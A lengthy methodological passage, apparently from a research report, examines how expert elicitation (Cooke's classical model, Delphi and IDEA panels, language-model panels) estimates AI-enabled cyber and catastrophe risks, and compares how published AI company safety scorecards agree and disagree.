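For single-number predictions, most of the gain in accuracy comes from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging experts' medians gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Compared with averaging medians, equal weights therefore cut the error by 32% and performance weights by 39%. A scorecard publisher with little time could get most of that improvement by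 asking for ranges and weighting experts equally, which requires no seed questions.

Performance weighting also depends on good scores reflecting lasting skill. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the experts in a panel 1,000 times. If good scores were due to luck, the real panels should have resembled the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration was better than in at least 95% of the shuffles, whereas luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that the differences between experts could still be noise in about a fifth of the studies.

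On some seed questions, nearly all experts err in the same direction, so the choice of seeds matters a great deal. In a study of ice sheets, Nane and Cooke recorded the percentile of each expert's distribution at which the true value fell. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in these percentiles, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. The experts may still have differed in overconfidence, which this analysis can miss because it compares their average percentiles. If the true values fall near the bottom of an expert's distributions half the time and near the top the other half, that expert averages about 50, as a perfectly calibrated expert would.

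### Seed questions for AI risk

No published AI risk study appears to have used performance weights. Saeri and colleagues chose their Delphi experts by credentials, requiring at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises before they estimate risks. These are useful practice but don't affect how much weight each expert's estimates get. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against ground truth a key unresolved challenge. It notes that ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

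A good seed question comes from the experts' own field, has a precisely defined numerical answer that they can't look up, and resembles the question the panel has to answer. Cooke and colleagues suggest thinking of an experiment that would settle the panel's question, then looking for a similar one that somebody has run but not published. Suppose a panel must estimate how much money criminals will steal next year with phishing emails written by AI. The ideal experiment is impossible, but a security firm may have sent AI-written test emails to 500 employees of a bank. Asking what share of them clicked would make a good seed question. So would asking how many days a developer took to fix a flaw that outsiders reported privately, or how an unreleased model scored on a dangerous-capability test.

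Questions about published benchmark scores or the dates of past incidents would mostly test memory. Seed questions also have to be fairly independent. If all ten concern the next generation of models and that generation turns out much stronger than expected, a cautious expert will err in the same direction on all ten. The calibration score would then count a single misjudgment as ten failures. AI progress is fast enough for this to be a serious problem, so the seed questions should cover several subjects, such as criminals' behaviour, companies' practices and the effectiveness of safeguards.

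Experts are usually scored on ten seed questions, which can still misrank them. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time. This expert scored better than a perfectly calibrated one in 24% of trials with five seed questions and in 14% with ten.

The Future of Life Institute could try seed questions on its reviewers fairly easily, because it already surveys companies. It could withhold a few numerical survey answers, such as how many people work on safety or how long outside testers had with a model, and ask reviewers to estimate them. The results would show which reviewers know what happens inside companies and which are overconfident, but not whether a company deserves a C, because there is no true grade to compare it with.

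### Carrying accuracy over to unprecedented events

The out-of-sample tests show that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same session. But analysts can rarely check the estimates the panel was convened to make. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to those estimates if the differences between experts come from something particular to the seed questions.

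The assumption is most reasonable when the real question breaks down into familiar steps. Someone who judges click rates and repair times well has probably learned how far to trust their own knowledge of cybercrime. The assumption is much weaker for a catastrophe caused by losing control of an AI system. An expert can do well on ordinary seed questions by assuming that next year will look much like this year, and the same habit would lead them to dismiss an unprecedented event.

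Asking experts for 5th and 95th percentiles on seed questions also provides almost no test of how well they estimate very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, and none of them occurs. That would happen 37% of the time if the expert were right, and 90% of the time if the true chance were 0.1%. So 100 questions would probably not reveal that an expert was wrong by a factor of ten. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) observes that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them and argues that policymakers can handle uncertainty in other ways besides asking for probabilities.

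Scores on questions with known answers are more useful for ruling experts out than for confirming that they are reliable. If half of someone's 90% ranges miss the true answer on familiar questions, there is little reason to trust their ranges on unfamiliar ones. A good score removes that reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the expert's ranges on unfamiliar questions can be trusted.

### Scalable Delphi

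*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), the fullest attempt to validate estimates of unobservable AI risks, follows the same reasoning. Lorenz and Fritz replace the human experts in a Delphi study with copies of a language model, each playing a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Since nobody can observe the quantities of interest, they set two conditions that any reliable method must meet. It must be accurate and well calibrated on similar quantities that can be checked, and its estimates must improve when it gets relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human panels only as corroboration, because human experts can be wrong too.

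For the first condition, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks that measure how often AI agents find or exploit software flaws. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five to estimate it from the others. For the two frontier models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' results.

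The models probably weren't just remembering the scores. Two of the three benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended. On the third, the models' errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the scores without any context.

The panels' overall correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 on BountyBench overstates their accuracy, however. BountyBench has separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws, and agents patch far more flaws than they detect, so guessing the average for each type of task is enough to give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

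The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each panelist gave a range of plausible values, and these ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. They call the estimates themselves well calibrated, but in a different sense from Cooke's. They grouped the estimates by size and compared the average estimate in each group with the average true rate, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Risk modeling requires information about how wrong each estimate might be, and these ranges are a poor guide to that.

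The benchmark test also left out most of the Delphi method. The panelists answered once, without seeing anyone else's reasons, so the test doesn't show whether discussion helps. In a separate exercise on ransomware, it made one panelist's estimate worse. The briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five Claude panelists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but after seeing the panel's summary, it treated its own answer as an outlier and lowered it to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz traced the mistake through the model's reasoning and fixed it by rewording the question.

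Five panelists running on one model are also far from independent. In the ransomware exercise, changing the specialist role moved first-round estimates by 2.4 points on average, and changing the underlying model moved them by 4.8. After the panelists saw the summary, the differences between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while those between models hardly changed. A different model is therefore a better source of a second opinion than another role on the same model.

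Lorenz and Fritz tested the second condition by hiding the names of the agents and benchmarks. Correlations on two of the benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to −0.22 and −0.40. The negative values partly come from the test's design. Anyone who guesses the average of the remaining agents will get a correlation of −1, because removing a strong agent lowers that average. Still, the panels clearly used the evidence, and most of the improvement came from learning which AI models the agents ran on.

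A scorecard publisher could check human reviewers for reputation bias in a similar way, by giving some of them a company's full file and others only its name. If the two groups' grades matched, the file probably made little difference. A company's name is legitimate evidence for predicting a benchmark score, but a safety grade should depend on what is in the file.

The corroborating evidence is mixed. The panels agreed with human cyber-risk panels on most quantities. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise in which the human experts had used Cooke's method. They say the models' estimates tracked the experts' over shorter periods. But for 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated that melting ice sheets would add about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm.

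### From benchmark scores to harm

A missing benchmark score is a fairly easy thing to estimate, because the panel sees how many similar agents did on the same tasks. Harm depends on much more. For cybercrime, a simple model is

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × average loss.

The benchmarks test something close to the chance of success, and only for AI agents working on prepared tasks. If the true chance is 50% and a panel's estimate is off by five percentage points, that error changes the estimated harm by a tenth. Estimates of the other factors can be off by far more. For ransomware attacks helped by the most capable AI in the exercise, the Claude panel estimated 175 attackers making 900 attempts each, while the GPT panel estimated 27 attackers making 310 each. The totals, 157,500 and 8,370 attempts, differ 19-fold, even though the two models had predicted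 benchmark scores about equally well.

The panels were also less accurate when they had to extrapolate beyond what they had seen, as forecasts of unprecedented harm always require. On CyberGym, the largest benchmark, their estimates were furthest off when the hidden agent was better than all the others.

Touzet and colleagues call for validated ways of translating laboratory results into real-world risk. Researchers could study an attack's chance of success by having people of known skill attack practice networks with and without a model's help, then checking whether benchmark scores predict how much the help matters. The number of attackers is harder to study because it depends on policing, how well other work pays and which tools criminals have heard of. Even after attacks happen, police see only those that victims report.

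## Delphi and IDEA panels on AI risk

Cooke's classical model can combine experts' answers without any contact between the experts. Researchers have also used Delphi and IDEA for AI risk, and in these procedures experts see each other's estimates and reasons, then revise their own. Experts who misread a question or missed a fact can correct the mistake. But the other experts can also persuade someone to abandon a correct estimate, which makes the panel agree more without making it more accurate.

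### How the two procedures work

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with prominent colleagues and to change their minds without embarrassment.

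IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes it, experts estimate each quantity on their own, discuss their estimates as a group and then revise them, and an analyst combines the revised estimates mathematically. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting experts choose their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow.

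The analyst then has to make the ranges comparable. One simple method scales each side of the range in proportion to the confidence level. If an expert gives a best guess of 40 and is 50% confident in a range of 30 to 60, an 80% range is 80/50 = 1.6 times as wide on each side of the best guess, so it runs from 24 to 72. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the range widens linearly with confidence.

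Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe the purpose of the discussion in IDEA as clearing up ambiguous wording, encouraging critical thinking and sharing evidence. The discussion is not supposed to produce a consensus. Delphi can serve some of these purposes in writing, but an expert who finds a question unclear may have to wait weeks for the next round, and may not get an answer then.

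### Accuracy and agreement

For any set of estimates,

(group average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − group average)².

The last term measures how much the experts disagree. Suppose the truth is 30 and three experts answer 20, 40 and 60. Their average is 40, which is 10 too high. After feedback they answer 35, 40 and 45. The typical expert is now much closer to the truth, and the experts disagree much less, but their average is still 10 too high. Feedback improves a panel's answer only if it moves the average toward the truth, which happens when the experts with the worst estimates change them the most.

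Experiments suggest that Delphi and IDEA panels often make estimates more accurate. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi panels with simple averages of independent estimates. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Many of the experiments used students and general knowledge questions, though, so someone in the group may have known the answer. For IDEA, Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Anca Hanea and others in which discussion made answers more accurate.

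There is also evidence that feedback can increase agreement without improving accuracy. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), 144 students estimated facts about Switzerland several times, and some of them saw what the others had answered. Their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group was no more accurate. Unlike the students, who saw only numbers, Delphi and IDEA panelists also see each other's reasons, which should help them tell a well-informed outlier from a careless one. Reasons may help less with unprecedented AI risks, because no panelist has observed the outcome.

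### 272 experts and 24 risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest attempt to get probabilities for a full range of AI risks. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, experts could revise their answers after seeing charts of the panel's ratings, other experts' comments and summaries of those comments written by a language model. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

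The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments take no additional measures. The averages for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and for the concentration of power (18.0%) were among the highest. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The estimate fell most for competition between AI developers, by about ten percentage points to 7%.

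These averages can hide large disagreements. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10%, even though nine of the ten consider a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply in how much probability they gave to the worst outcomes, so medians would be useful too. The published 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5%, comes from resampling the experts. It shows how much the average might change with a similar panel, but it doesn't measure how far the average might be from the true value.

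Three rounds of feedback didn't clear up every ambiguity. One expert who was rating AI that works worse for some groups than others gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function, which may keep some patients from getting transplants. It was unclear whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what would occur with the most plausible alternative. An expert who counts every death will give a higher severity rating than one who counts only the extra deaths, even if they agree about everything else. A moderator could have settled this quickly in a live discussion.

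### What counts as consensus

Saeri and colleagues also asked the panel to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk. They defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the group-risk pairs with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

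Some of this contrast arises because the median tends to fall in the middle of the scale when experts disagree. If slightly under half the panel scores a group 1, slightly under half scores it 5 and the rest score it 3, the median is 3, even though hardly anyone thinks the group is moderately vulnerable. A median of 5 is possible only if about half the panel or more chose 5. The "moderate" category therefore contains both groups that experts consider moderately vulnerable and groups they disagree about.

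The 90% condition is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, because ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of 3, while only 4 and 5 are within one point of 5. A panel that split 30% for 2, 30% for 3 and 30% for 4 would meet the condition, even though some members think a group is minimally vulnerable and others think it is highly vulnerable.

An additional condition prevents this, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The methods section requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median, the supplement requires more than 50%, and the captions omit the condition. The choice matters because a median of 5 almost guarantees that more than 50% of experts chose it, while a median of 3 does not. If Saeri and colleagues applied either version, it would have widened the gap between 81% and 14%.

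They applied no consensus rule to severity, reasoning that such rules don't suit full probability distributions. This is reasonable, but it means the study's consensus results concern who is vulnerable and who is responsible, and don't support the probabilities of catastrophe. The results on responsibility also need care because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, better evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk, but disagreement about who should deal with it is mostly about values.

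### Two checks on the probabilities

Each expert also chose, from the 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th in these choices but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks that were on their minds, or given weight to concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The definition of overreliance supports the second explanation. It includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but none of the severity scale's ten kinds of harm covers relationships or mental health. An expert who thought AI would leave millions of people lonelier had no obvious place to record that. The choices and the severity ratings also came from different groups of people, since everyone chose from all 24 risks but rated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

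Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%. The Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks is at least 60 times as high. But one of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study defined it as more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or something comparable. Both sets of estimates could be right, because a $100 billion loss is far more likely than 800 million deaths. A fair comparison would give both groups the same definition.

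Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. For a 10% estimate, that range is 1% to 100%. They acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. A different definition is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the gap.

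### A pilot on malware

SaferAI's pilot in early 2025 covered a much narrower question. The panel estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large American company would succeed in creating and deploying malware. Forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% if the group had no help from AI. Murray and colleagues described five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked the panel how the chance would change if each task were the hardest that the group's language model could solve. The tasks had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours each.

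Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven stayed to the end. The researchers excluded two more because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. Leaving out answers to the wrong question is sensible, but excluding people after seeing their estimates can also remove genuine dissent. A short comprehension test before the first estimate would be safer.

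The experts worked in two groups. For each task they had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The table shows the average estimates for four of the five tasks, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

| Fastest human time | Group A before discussion | Group A after | Group B before discussion | Group B after |
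|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |

On the easiest task, discussion apparently corrected an outlying estimate, as intended. One member of Group B first answered 75%, which made little sense for a task that would barely help a competent criminal, and then changed it to 30%. Without that expert, the group's first average would have been 25%.

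After discussion of the 244-minute task, estimates were closer together within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages had grown from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A's range narrowed from 40–60% to 55–60%, and both remaining members of Group B settled on 33%. Anyone who saw only one group's final estimates would have thought that experts largely agreed.

Both groups had reasonable arguments. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that hacking challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Because the groups did not meet together, neither had to answer the other's argument.

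The groups had only three and two members, too few to tell how much of the gap between them came from conformity. They already differed on the second task before discussing it, which could reflect their members' prior views or their first conversation. Task order may also have affected the estimates, because some participants felt pushed to raise their answer each time the tasks got harder.

Overall, the panel estimated a 30 to 35% chance of success with the models available at the time, and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Much of the second range depends on what experts assumed about details the question didn't specify. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task every time or only once.

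### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI then ran a larger study that gave experts weeks instead of minutes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and used a human panel for one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They made their first estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised them.

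The workload was heavy, at 200 numbers in each round. The model had ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups and the cost of recovery, and each needed an estimate for five levels of AI capability, with four numbers per estimate. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for a factor at every level of capability.

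In the workshop, experts gave reasons for their disagreements that could not be inferred from their numbers alone. Some thought better AI would bring in few new ransomware criminals, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by an established gang. One gang, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom, and many said they could infer little about this from a hacking benchmark.

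These arguments may be more useful than a narrower range of estimates would have been, because they show researchers what to investigate. For example, researchers can look into whether independent ransomware groups are becoming more common, or test how well a strong coding model negotiates.

Experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities. Only the spread for quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas one expert can predict ten times as many attacks as another.

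As with the simulated panels in *Scalable Delphi*, these differences multiply when the model combines its factors. Murray and colleagues drew each simulated result from one expert's answers, so the combined distribution preserves these disagreements. The average increase in risk was above the distribution's 75th percentile because a small share of very high results pulled it up. A planner who saw only the average could mistake it for a typical expert's view.

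Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore almost as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it.

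A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who has investigated ransomware gangs for years may have good reason to be confident in a view the rest of the panel doesn't share. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the whole panel could be far from the truth, and this check can't detect that. Seed questions could detect it, at least on related subjects.

### Estimating a probability and assigning a grade

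Once the outcome is known, anyone can score a probability. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who said 20% gets 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Averaging each expert's scores over many forecasts shows who was more accurate.

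Anthropic's C+ can't be checked against later events the way a probability estimate can, because the grade doesn't specify how likely any outcome is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes the same criticism of verbal predictions, such as that AI will increase risk "significantly". If a risk model instead predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay flat, the modelers know they have to review it.

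Many of the probabilities in the AI studies will still be hard to score. The Delphi panel gave one set of estimates assuming no new safety measures and another assuming new measures, and at most one of those assumptions will hold. Someone would also have to decide whether a "global breakdown of truth and trust", one of the catastrophes on the severity scale, had occurred.

Even if none of the 18 risks caused a catastrophe by 2030, it would be hard to say whether the panel had exaggerated. If each has a 10% chance of doing so and the risks are independent, the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If they all occur together or not at all, the chance is 90%. Saeri and colleagues expect such outcomes to be correlated but did not ask the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe. That question would have been useful because it has a single answer that everyone can check in 2030.

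Scorecard publishers could ask the reviewers who grade a company to also estimate the chance that, within a year, it will release a major model without the safety results its framework promises. Events like this are common enough for reviewers to build a track record. Reviewers who keep misjudging what a company will do probably don't understand it well enough to grade it, though accurate forecasts wouldn't prove their grades right.

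### Who is on the panel, and what they share

Experts who agree to join a panel may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all experts put a risk at 20% and the other half at 2%, for an average of 11%. If the worried half are twice as likely to take part, the panel's average will be 14%. More rounds won't correct this, because the experts who didn't join don't take part in them.

Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations, of which 163 led to a completed survey. The other 109 experts apparently came through professional contacts and a public self-nomination form. About 79% of the panel was from North America or Europe. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than experts in general, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

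The panelists also decided which risks they were experts on, and on average claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of raters. If everyone had also rated the same two or three risks, the analysts could have checked whether some groups were more pessimistic than others.

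Experts who have read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, nine experts are worth about 3.5 and 272 are worth about five. A large panel is therefore good for covering many subjects and finding rare arguments, but the 272 experts may not be much more accurate than a small, varied panel.

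Some people were also involved in more than one study. Three of the pilot's named participants are co-authors of the later ransomware study, and Malcolm Murray, who led both of those studies, is also a co-author of the Delphi study. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement between the studies weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

Feedback can be another source of shared error. Every Delphi panelist could read the same AI-written summary of the comments, so a misleading summary could have influenced all of them in the same direction. A summary similarly misled the one simulated ransomware panelist who had read the question correctly.

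Experts can reject false estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which researchers secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities and their rationales with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert objected to all three replacements. But this was one person whose job was to look for errors, which is easier than continuing to disagree with eight colleagues.

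Organisers can measure conformity by assigning experts at random to several groups that discuss the same questions separately. If the groups end up with similar estimates, the result probably doesn't depend on who spoke first. If each group agrees internally but differs from the others, as in SaferAI's pilot, the spread between groups is a better guide to the uncertainty than the spread within any one group.

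## Where published AI scorecards agree and disagree

Several organisations score the same AI companies, so anyone can check one scorecard against another without waiting for incidents. If separate teams put the companies in the same order, that order probably doesn't come from one team's rubric or one panel's opinions. This reasoning holds only if the teams measure the same thing and work independently, and AI scorecards don't fully meet either condition.

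### The scores side by side

The first two columns of the table show scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its Summer 2026 edition, on a scale where an A+ is 4.3. The third shows the percentages that Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave to companies' safety frameworks in 2025. The last shows scores out of 100 from the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

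| Company | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | – | 26 |
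| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | – | 32 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | 18 |

The transparency scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral are their 2024 scores minus the declines that Wan and colleagues report. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its 2025 scores are best compared with the December columns. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, when Stelling and colleagues compared it with their own.

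Anthropic has the highest score in every column, but the order of the other companies varies. Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between the two editions of the safety index, but that moved it across the 2.3 cutoff, from a C+ to a C. The Future of Life Institute gives the new grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

The scorecards also cover different companies. G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings and IBM came first in the transparency index, but neither appears in the safety index. SaferAI leaves out companies that have published no framework, while the Future of Life Institute includes them and gives them low grades for not publishing one.

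### How much five companies can show

Only five companies appear in both the December safety index and SaferAI's ratings. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)].

The safety index ranks the five companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta. SaferAI ranks them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place and Meta differs by two, so the squared differences add up to 6 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

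A rank correlation of 0.70 across five companies could plausibly arise by chance. Five companies have only 120 possible orders, and 28 of them would give a correlation at least this strong in one direction or the other, so the two-sided p-value is 0.23. Even a correlation of 0.90 would have a p-value of 0.08 (10 in 120), and only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would fall below the usual 0.05. The scorecards would need about nine companies in common for a correlation of 0.70 to reach that level.

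The 0.70 correlation also depends on two very small gaps. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, and the December safety index puts xAI 0.07 grade points above Meta. Reversing either pair would raise it to 0.90, and reversing both would raise it to 1.

A scorecard's ranking can also change a lot between editions. Bommasani and colleagues scored six companies in both the 2023 and 2025 transparency indexes, and the two rankings correlate at −0.66. Meta fell from first of the six to last, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first, although the questions also changed. The December and July safety indexes were more consistent, correlating at 0.90 for the same five companies.

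### Meta and Google DeepMind

The scorecards disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, and the safety index puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the scorecards complement rather than contradict each other. SaferAI counts only explicit commitments in a company's framework. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also consider evidence such as safety research and the reports companies publish with their models.

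Some evidence supports this explanation. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta zero for both. TIME reported that Meta did worse than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's first, broader ratings in 2024. The order reversed after SaferAI narrowed its scope to frameworks, but Meta published its first framework in the meantime, so the narrower scope may not be the only reason.

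The safety index offers a better test because one of its six domains covers only frameworks. If the scorecards disagree only because they cover different things, Meta's grade in that domain should be at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The July 2025 grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Edition | Google DeepMind overall | Meta overall | Google DeepMind, frameworks | Meta, frameworks |
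|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.76 | 1.06 | D+ | D+ |
| December 2025 | 2.08 | 1.10 | C+ | D+ |
| July 2026 | 2.01 | 1.32 | C | C- |

Meta isn't ahead of Google DeepMind in any edition. In both July editions, it is much closer to Google DeepMind on frameworks than overall, as SaferAI's explanation predicts. But in December, the gap on frameworks is a full letter grade, about the same as the gap overall.

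Google DeepMind's framework grade rose from D+ to C+ between July and December 2025, but SaferAI's view of the company apparently changed much less. The evidence sheets for the July edition include percentage scores, with criteria and weights that match SaferAI's. Google DeepMind scored 17% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and 16% in its *Risk Governance* (2025). Stelling and colleagues later gave it 22% and 11%. Both pairs of scores average 16.5%.

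SaferAI's explanation is therefore only partly right. Which headline score is most useful depends on what someone wants to know. SaferAI scores what a company has promised in writing. The safety index is meant to show how responsibly a company develops and deploys AI, and AI Lab Watch tracks what companies do about safety, with an emphasis on existential catastrophe. Meta could be slightly ahead on SaferAI's score and far behind on the other two. But the fact that the scorecards measure different things can't explain why SaferAI and the index's reviewers disagree about the frameworks themselves.

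### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors face a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, with an average of 0.54. It traced the disagreement to differences in scope (which qualities an agency includes), measurement (how it scores a quality that others also include) and weight (how much each quality counts).

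A simplified version of the calculation works for any two scorecards that use weighted averages. If both include a criterion, with weights w₁ and w₂ and scores x₁ and x₂, its contribution to the difference between the totals is

w₂x₂ − w₁x₁ = w₂(x₂ − x₁) + (w₂ − w₁)x₁.

The first term on the right is measurement and the second is weight. A criterion that only one scorecard includes counts as scope.

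Suppose one scorecard gives a company 60 for testing and 40 for governance, weighted equally, for a total of 50. Another gives it 80 for testing, 40 for governance and 90 for research, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 66. The second total is 16 points higher. Scope adds 18 points (0.2 × 90) because only the second scorecard covers research, measurement adds 8 (0.4 × 20) because the second scores testing higher, and weight subtracts 10 because testing and governance count for less.

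Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attribute 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. If AI scorecards disagree for similar reasons, arguing about weights is less useful than finding out why two teams score the same quality differently.

The same three sources help explain the Meta and Google DeepMind case, although letter grades allow only a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. Scope probably explains most of the gap in the two July editions of the safety index, because the gap shrinks when only frameworks are counted. It explains almost none of the gap in the December edition.

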